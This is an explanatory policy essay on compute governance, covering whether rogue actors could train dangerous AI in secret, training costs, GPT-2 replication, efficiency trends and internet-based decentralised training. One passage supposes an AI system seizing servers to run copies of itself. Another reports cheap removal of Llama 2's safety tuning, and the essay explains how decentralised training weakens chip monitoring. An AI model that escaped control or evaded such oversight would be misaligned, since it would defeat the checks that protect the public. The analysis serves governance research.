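# Could a rogue actor train a dangerous AI in secret, and could compute limits or monitoring stop it?

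## The question, and what training a powerful AI requires

Developers train the most capable AI systems by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Policies that make use of this need for chips are called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing work that goes into a model or the chips that do the work. A government that can count the chips and see who uses them could, in principle, learn of a dangerous training run before it ends, and set conditions on it or stop it.

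The standard objection to rules on AI training is that they bind only the people who follow them. On this view, a rogue actor will train the dangerous system anyway, in a hidden data centre or on machines scattered across the internet, and those who followed the rules will have held back for nothing. A rogue actor here means a person, group, company or state that trains AI in breach of the rules or outside their reach.

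### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection runs like this:

1. A rogue actor can obtain what it takes to train a dangerous AI.
2. The actor can keep the training from the authorities until it is finished.
3. One success is enough for catastrophe.
4. So controls on institutions (AI companies, cloud providers, chip sellers) fail.

Whether rogue actors can get the means to train a dangerous AI depends mostly on prices and markets. The evidence includes the falling cost of reproducing older models, the models that volunteers and start-ups have trained over ordinary internet links, and the trade in smuggled and rented chips. Whether they could do it in secret is harder to test, because there is no record of projects that were never discovered. The closest evidence comes from secret nuclear programmes, the bans on human cloning and gene-edited babies, and technical work on detecting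 training runs inside known data centres and finding hidden ones. Whether they could be stopped depends on how well licensing laws, monitoring, speed caps and searches work.

How useful a control is depends on whether one successful rogue training run is enough to cause catastrophe, and no data settle that question. A control that stops 95 of 100 rogue runs is excellent if harm grows with the number of successes, but nearly worthless if the first success ends civilisation.

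The list also leaves out a premise that the conclusion needs: somebody who has the means must want to use them.

### One success is enough: the vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised both the missing premise and the claim about a single success. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

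His main example is a counterfactual world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to make. In the counterfactual world, the method couldn't be kept secret because other physicists would find it, and confiscation would fail because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened.

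The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

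The more destructive an act is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. Most cities would probably survive in a world where such groups could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if they could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. The objection to compute controls holds only if rogue AI resembles the pathogen, because a control that stops most attempts is worth having if rogue AI resembles the bomb.

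Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson responded to the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), before its journal publication. He doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction, and he stressed the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

Another reply, specific to AI, accepts that rogue training will happen but denies that one success must be fatal. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from when GPT-4 was the leading model, Heim, a compute governance researcher, argues that governments and large companies should be able to train considerably better models than any small group can, and use them for defence. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can find and patch holes first, but much less comforting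 for a pathogen, because a better model does not undo the release. Heim and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, were not reassured either, since this kind of defence might mean AI systems fighting one another too fast for people to follow.

### Who the rogue actor is, and how it gets the model

An individual or a small group has the least money and may have nothing to lose. A company that breaks its own country's rules is much better placed, because it may already rent thousands of chips and employ people who know how to use them. But it also has an address, staff who may talk, and assets that a court can seize. A state can build its own sites and pass its own laws, so only other states can enforce limits on it.

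Their motives differ as well. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people with very unusual values, whereas a company or government might train a dangerous system for ordinary reasons, such as profit or fear of a rival. He treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability, in which powerful actors have both the ability to cause devastation and an incentive to risk it. As an example, he imagines that careful calculation had left the Manhattan Project with a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Its leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

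How an actor gets a model matters as much as who the actor is. Retraining an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, requires far less than training a model from scratch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. Their work changed what the model was willing to answer but did not make it more capable, so it is evidence about the cost of redirecting a model but only weak evidence about the cost of creating a dangerous one. An actor who steals the weights, by hacking or through an insider, does no training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues put that at perhaps a few dozen for one copy of a large model of the time.

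Limits on chips can stop someone who trains a model from scratch. They do little against someone who retrains or steals an existing model, because the original developer has already done the compute-intensive training. The risk then depends on whether that developer publishes the model's weights and how well it guards them.

In a variant of the objection, the rogue actor is an AI system that acquires computing power, for instance by breaking into servers and running copies of itself. Heim, in the same interview, took the worry seriously but expected data centres to notice the intrusion. Servers have limited capacity, and he guessed that most data centres already use 80% or more of it, so the intruder would crowd out paying customers. He also wanted operators to have a physical off switch in case software failed to shut the machines down. His argument applies only to stolen capacity. A system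 that paid for its chips would look like any other customer, so the checks on human customers would have to catch it.

### What a training run consumes

A training run needs chips, electricity, data, skilled people and time. The amount of computation follows from a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the model processes in training. A text that the model reads twice counts twice toward D. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the factor of six. For each token, the program first runs the model forward to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which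 takes about four more.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that, for a fixed compute budget, the formula implies a direct trade-off between model size and the amount of training text. A budget of 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or a model twice as large on half as much text. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

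How long does a run of 10^25 FLOP take? The specification of Nvidia's H100 chip that Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page reproduces gives a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, on the assumption that the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation. Without that shortcut the peak is half as high, about 990 trillion. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. With 1,000 chips at 40% of peak speed:

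1,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^17) ≈ 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

Ten thousand chips at the same efficiency would finish in 29 days. At 30% of peak, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, the thousand chips would need about 390 days. An actor can therefore use fewer chips by training for longer, but would also have to stay hidden for longer.

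Running a thousand chips for 290 days takes about 7 million chip-hours. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a long-term reservation with Amazon cost $5.60 per chip-hour in early 2024. At that price, the run would cost about $39 million, not counting salaries or failed attempts. Many companies and almost any state could pay that, but very few individuals could. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, so this estimate will become outdated.

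The power demand that makes a frontier data centre conspicuous is lower for smaller training runs, because electricity use scales with the number of chips. At the power rating Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip H100 machine, 20,000 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. A thousand chips draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American households.

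### Why control settles on the chips

Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skilled people are scarce, but a government cannot easily measure talent, and civil liberties rightly limit its control over where people work or what they think about. Electricity is hard to restrict because it has so many other uses.

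Chips are different because they are physical objects. Only one user can occupy a given piece of a chip's capacity at a time, so the owner can shut others out. Inspectors can count chips and use their specifications to work out how much computing they can do. Sastry and colleagues also stress that the supply depends on very few firms. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. Controls could also leave ordinary computing unaffected, since data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

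Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This helps a regulator, who can reach a large share of all users through five companies. Use is more spread out. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the compute in operation. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which in most cases gives much the same ratios as the 16-bit speed in the example above.) A regulator who watched only the leading developers would therefore miss a lot of capacity. The thousand chips in the example are one in 20,000 of the world total, so a count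 of the world's chips would have to be extremely accurate to reveal that they were missing.

Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres are easy to identify from above, but that an inspector cannot learn which models are inside just by finding the building. Data centres run plenty of other work, so closer monitoring means looking into the business of customers who have done nothing wrong.

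The larger weakness of compute controls is that they may not last. Better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily lower the cost of any given capability. Training across scattered machines, which Sastry and colleagues considered infeasible at massive scale in 2024, would also make large runs less dependent on large data centers. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute needed to match a particular past model falls over time, while the compute needed to match the current frontier rises. Much of the dispute depends on this distinction. If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, controlling chips works only until that level becomes cheap to reach. If the danger lies in having the most capable model of the day, control can last as long as more compute keeps producing better models. A model that helps design a pathogen looks like a fixed-level danger, because the human body does not become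 more resistant to disease as models improve.

### Preventing, detecting, delaying and deterring

Much of the quarrel over whether controls "work" comes from lumping together aims that a given measure may serve separately.

Preventing a training run means stopping the actor from completing it, usually by keeping the chips out of its hands. Bostrom thinks that restricting access to materials works very well against some threats and is useless against others, depending on whether the ingredients are already widely available. For now, specialised AI chips are much closer in availability to enriched uranium than to window glass.

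Detection means learning of a training run in time to act. A chip register or a reporting duty for cloud providers helps with detection but doesn't stop anyone by itself. An authority must also have the power and the will to act on what it learns, which is easy to imagine against a company but much harder against a nuclear-armed state.

Delaying a dangerous technology can decide the outcome, even if nothing prevents it. Bostrom argues that even if every dangerous technology will arrive eventually, it matters whether the protective ones arrive first. He also observes that a new technology may for some years require special equipment, so that only a small group can misuse it, and that those years are an opportunity to prepare something more lasting. Heim claims little more for compute controls than a delay of some years. So even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that controls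 on institutions "fail". A rogue run that succeeds in ten years, after the world has spent that time on vaccines and secure software, may do less damage than the same run next spring.

Deterrence depends on how likely an actor thinks it is to be caught and how large a penalty it expects. It therefore requires detection and an actor with something to lose, as companies and most governments have. Because the apocalyptic residual has nothing to lose, Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator.

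While training stays expensive, people whom no penalty can deter are less of a problem for control than they seem. They are mostly individuals and small groups, and almost none of them can afford a $39 million training run. If the cost of training a dangerous model falls to what such a group can afford, and the hardware is ordinary, the authorities have to catch the attempt while it is under way. In Bostrom's extreme example, this could require everybody to wear a camera and a microphone around the neck, with software reviewing the recordings as they come in.

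## GPT-2 and the falling cost of copying a frontier model

On 14 February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing.

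OpenAI didn't expect withholding GPT-2 to prevent copying for long. It acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result. It hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, and that AI researchers would use the time to discuss when a model should stay unpublished. The episode tested secrecy much more than control of chips, because the computation behind GPT-2 cost about $43,000, which many university departments could have afforded.

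### The students who copied it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had a copy by early summer. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the work, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never used this type of model before. Training took around a week on chips that Google lent him through a research programme, and he thought this hardware was more powerful than OpenAI's. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking with other researchers, according to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

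Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their model, after OpenAI released a half-sized GPT-2 in August 2019 but before it released the full version in November. Google again supplied the computation, which they and their colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model by other academics, and recreated GPT-2's unreleased training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had done. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as the original. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the false assumption that GPT-2 was hard to copy.

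The rebuilt dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText became the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet released a full-sized version. Persuasion kept well-meaning people from publishing for about half a year, and would presumably do less to restrain people who meant harm. Both student projects ran on Google's chips with Google's consent, so Google could have refused. The case is good evidence that knowledge of how to build a model spreads within months, but it doesn't show that someone can train one without the chip owner knowing.

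### What happened to the feared harm

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019), having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had been watching websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but those people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not reveal what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private.

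Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies and got usable propaganda. But by November, withholding the full model offered little protection, because anyone could already download a half-sized version that wrote almost as credibly. In a Cornell survey that OpenAI cited, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version.

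Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, looked back on it in 2024. In the passages Willison (2024) excerpted, he warned against justifying present policy with imagined future risks, because governments rarely hand back powers once they have them. He still stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor how AI spreads.

People cite GPT-2 as evidence both that withholding models is futile and that warnings about AI are overblown. It is weak evidence against the warnings, because GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page and we can learn little from it about a model that could help a virologist. It is better evidence that withholding models is futile, but the outsiders who copied it spent about as much on computation as OpenAI had. Copying was feasible in 2019 because even frontier models were cheap to train. By 2023 they no longer were, and GPT-4 reportedly cost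 up to $100 million to train.

### The same model for the price of a dinner

Reproducing GPT-2 is now a standard exercise. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a public program for training small language models by a founding member of OpenAI, has a leaderboard for the shortest time in which one machine with eight H100 chips can reach GPT-2's level. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), the original run used 32 Google chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. The January 2026 run took 3.04 hours and cost about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

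By 9 March the record was 1.80 hours, according to Karpathy's *Leaderboard* notes (2026). At nanochat's rate of $24 an hour for the machine, that run costs $43, one thousandth of the 2019 figure. An automated research agent found all the improvements that cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

"GPT-2's level" here means its average score over 22 tests, so the new model matches GPT-2 on that average but isn't the same model. The score is also noisy. When Karpathy repeated an earlier March run seven times with identical settings, three runs scored below GPT-2.

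The 2019 run used 5,376 chip-hours and the January 2026 run used about 24, a factor of 221. Faster chips account for about a factor of eight, based on the peak speeds of an H100 and the chip Google rented out in 2019. The remaining factor of roughly 27 comes from better algorithms, cleaner training text, and any difference in how fully the programs used the chips. Over seven years, that is about 1.6-fold a year, which is slower than any of the published estimates discussed below, so a rate measured at one model size may not apply to another.

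### More actors catch up while the leaders pull ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of what falling costs do to the distribution of capabilities. Let *i* be the money an actor spends on training compute and *p* the performance of the resulting model. Then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms do. If performance *p* stays fixed, the money needed to reach it falls over time, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If investment *i* stays fixed instead, each actor's performance rises, which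 they call the performance effect.

Suppose a dangerous capability, X, appears above a certain level of performance. The biggest spenders reach it first. A few years later a mid-sized company can train a model with X, and eventually an individual can. By then the biggest spenders have moved well beyond X, because they benefit from the same improvements.

Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone learns of new methods at once. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and have largely stopped publishing their methods, and both changes favour them. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4.

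The leader's advantage can also shrink for other reasons. Followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody can get far ahead on that task now. The gap also closes at once if a leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. Some capabilities may never have needed a large training run. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues note that such specialised biological models could help with weapons while using far less compute than the amounts regulators watch for.

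If efficiency keeps improving, the first premise of the objection about rogue actors will eventually come true for any fixed capability, but it is unclear how long that will take.

### How fast does efficiency rise?

Researchers have given answers that differ by a factor of twenty, partly because they are measuring different things.

The lowest commonly cited figure, about 3x a year, comes from work by Ho and colleagues on how accurately language models predict text. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives their result as a doubling of efficiency every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.9x to 4.8x. The measure excludes improvements that make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text, including much of what developers now do after pretraining.

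Epoch AI's later estimate of about 6x a year uses a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks, so it also includes gains from post-training. The estimate has a wide uncertainty range because developers publish few figures on training compute and outsiders have to guess the rest.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates, from 16x to 60x a year. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given capability level shrinks after a larger model has reached that level. Later developers have an advantage over the first because they can train on the stronger model's output, and the compute that went into that model isn't counted in their total. Each of these trends is based on a small number of models.

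Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it reaches 10^24 after ln(100) ÷ ln(*r*) years:

| Annual improvement | What the estimate tracks | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Accuracy in predicting text | 4.2 |
| 6x | Combined benchmark scores | 2.6 |
| 16x | Catching up with an existing model, low end | 1.7 |
| 60x | Catching up with an existing model, high end | 1.1 |

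With the earlier example's thousand H100s at 40% of peak, the first run would take about eight years and the second 29 days. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the cost falls from about $390 million to $3.9 million. Chips are also getting cheaper, and Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computation per dollar roughly every two years. Combined with a 3x yearly fall in the computation needed, that cuts the cost by a little over 4x a year.

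The catch-up measure is the rate that best fits a rogue actor, who is assumed to be copying something that already exists. But much of that speed may depend on learning from a stronger model, and an actor without access to one would presumably move more slowly. All of these rates are also averages over past years. Kembery expects models to shrink, making legal compute thresholds less effective, but allows that unknown limits could make progress level off.

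### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known recent example of catching up to frontier models cheaply is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024. Its technical report put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

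The compute follows from the formula C = 6ND. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and which V3 beat on most tests. A sixfold reduction in 21 months is about 2.8x a year, and the true rate must have been higher because V3 was the better model. So V3 was a strong result and roughly in line with the existing trend.

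DeepSeek's report says that the $5.576 million price of V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips by the hour. A newcomer with $5.6 million and nothing else could not have produced V3. The figure is a much better guide to what a second company would spend to repeat the run using DeepSeek's published methods, which is the cost that matters for proliferation.

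It would have little reason to bother, however, since DeepSeek gave the weights away.

### How far open-weight models trail

An actor who downloads a model only has to wait until an open-weight model matches the best closed one, not until training gets cheap.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a gap of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. These figures probably understate the gap somewhat, because they are based on benchmarks, and a developer can more easily match a rival's test scores than its performance on long, unfamiliar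 work.

Even so, the gap is months, while every row of the table above gives more than a year. For anyone who wants a near-frontier model, waiting for a well-funded company to publish one is faster than training one, and it costs almost nothing. As with Llama 2, others can remove the safeguards by further training. The companies that publish models are large, known and within reach of the law, so governments can regulate publication more easily than secret training if they choose to, but nobody can recall models that are already published.

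### Is a trailing model dangerous?

Models a year or so behind the frontier may not be able to do much damage. The most direct evidence concerns biology, where people fear that a model could guide an untrained person through laboratory work that used to require years of practice.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. One group could use leading language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Together, the tasks modelled the steps a laboratory takes to build a virus from genetic material. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI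 help and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

That is mildly reassuring. Most novices failed with or without help, apparently because laboratory work takes skill that text does not easily convey. But with only about 6% of each group succeeding, a trial of this size would probably miss a real doubling of the success rate. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist with a specific gap in knowledge might gain more or less from the help. The models it used date from mid-2025. If open-weight models lag the frontier by less than a year, those available in autumn 2026 are at least as capable as the ones tested, so the trial can't show what today's open-weight models make possible.

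If these models do become dangerous, defenders will by then hold stronger ones, as Heim argued in his interview and Pilz and colleagues explain in more detail. The largest developers can test for a dangerous capability, warn the government, and use their better models to prepare before the capability spreads. Defenders can also run far more copies, which helps even if the models on both sides are equally good.

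The plan depends on several conditions, most of which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Developers have to notice the capability, and without rigorous testing they may learn of it only after release. They then have to tell someone, and the lead has to last long enough for people to act. That depends heavily on how the capability spreads. Four years might be enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine, but three months is hardly enough to get hospitals to update their software.

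Defence also has to be possible, and biology is again the hard case. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Any cure would still have to be tested, manufactured and given to patients, and a better model speeds up only some of those steps. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities before the capabilities arrive.

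## Training over the internet, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Falling costs reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. Separate research aims to let those chips be spread across different sites. Since 2024, start-ups and their volunteers have trained language models on machines in different cities and countries, connected over the ordinary internet. If this works at large scale, regulators can no longer count on finding a few enormous data centres.

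In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines and no single owner controls them all. A company with five sites is as easy to regulate as a company with one, so the objection about rogue actors mostly concerns decentralised training.

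### Why the chips normally sit side by side

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different batches of text. After each batch, every group has a gradient, a list of proposed changes with one number for each parameter. The groups average their gradients, all apply the same change, and move on to the next batch. Each group therefore has to exchange a message about as large as the model at every step.

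Data centres have special wiring that carries hundreds of gigabytes a second inside one machine and tens of gigabytes a second between machines, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between machines.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if people trained DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each number takes 32 bits and has to travel both out and back, so a single exchange would take

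2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years.

Breakdowns are the other difficulty, because all the copies train in step and one failed chip can stop the whole run. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta had spare machines and staff on hand. Volunteers also switch their machines off without warning.

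### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Most of the open projects build on DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for many steps, on its own share of the text.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference sums up everything its copy learned in the round.
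4. The participants exchange these differences, average them, apply the average to the shared model, and begin the next round.

Write θ for the shared weights at the start of a round, θ_r for participant *r*'s weights at the end, and R for the number of participants. Then

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

new θ = θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) ÷ R

The step size α is often 1, which makes the new model the average of the participants' models. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments took up to 500 local steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic as much as 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

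Participants can also shrink what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the method behind the largest of the open runs. The program divides each participant's changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

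compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

The message is 146 times smaller, shrinking from 288 gigabytes to about 2 for a model with 72 billion parameters. The program stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

A further refinement, in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), lets participants go on training while parts of the update are in transit.

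### What is lost as machines are added

The copies diverge while they train separately, so averaging them usually produces a somewhat worse model than ordinary training, which keeps all the machines synchronized. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that, for most model sizes tested, training with two or more copies produced models that predicted text less well than ordinary training did. The gap shrank as models grew, and with two copies it disappeared above several billion parameters.

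Epoch AI calculates from those results that going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to reach the same quality. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and the largest run of this type combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time.

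### What the open projects have trained

The start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024. Up to 14 participants, each with eight H100s, trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes synchronising. The organisers chose who could take part.

Covenant AI dropped that restriction when it trained Covenant-72B. It launched the run in September 2025 and announced the finished model in March 2026. Anyone with a suitable machine could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency. At least 70 participants joined during the run.

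Because nobody vets the participants, the software has to check their work. A program called a validator applies some of the submitted updates to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve. It also compares the improvement on a participant's assigned text with that on other text, to catch people who copy someone else's update. In each round, the software averages only the best-scoring updates.

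Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on several models. The table gives their results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. The figures in the compute column come from the formula C = 6ND.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
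| Consilience (first run) | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than a Llama 2 model trained with similar compute, and Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B is the first of these internet-trained models to perform about as well as a model of its size trained in a data centre. It scored slightly below Llama 2 70B on some tests, such as choosing the most likely ending to a passage, after training on about half as much text.

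But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Even at 3x a year, the slowest published rate of algorithmic progress, a developer starting in September 2025 should have needed only about a tenth of Llama 2's compute to match it. Covenant-72B used more than half as much compute as Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between their model and its rivals mainly to data and training recipes rather than to the internet links. This is plausible, since participants spent about 94.5% of their time computing. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

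Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, so home computers couldn't take part. In *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival project, Cruz estimates that such a machine rents for about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody can join. The token count and the length of each round imply about 80 days of continuous training. With an average of 24 participants active at a time, renting the machines for that long would cost roughly $2.3 million. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost a little over twice as much and used seven times the compute.

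### Smaller machines, and reinforcement learning

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most privately owned machines. The start-up Pluralis instead cuts the model into consecutive slices and gives each participant one. A batch of text passes through the slices in order, and the corrections travel back in reverse order. Compression reduces the traffic between slices about a hundredfold.

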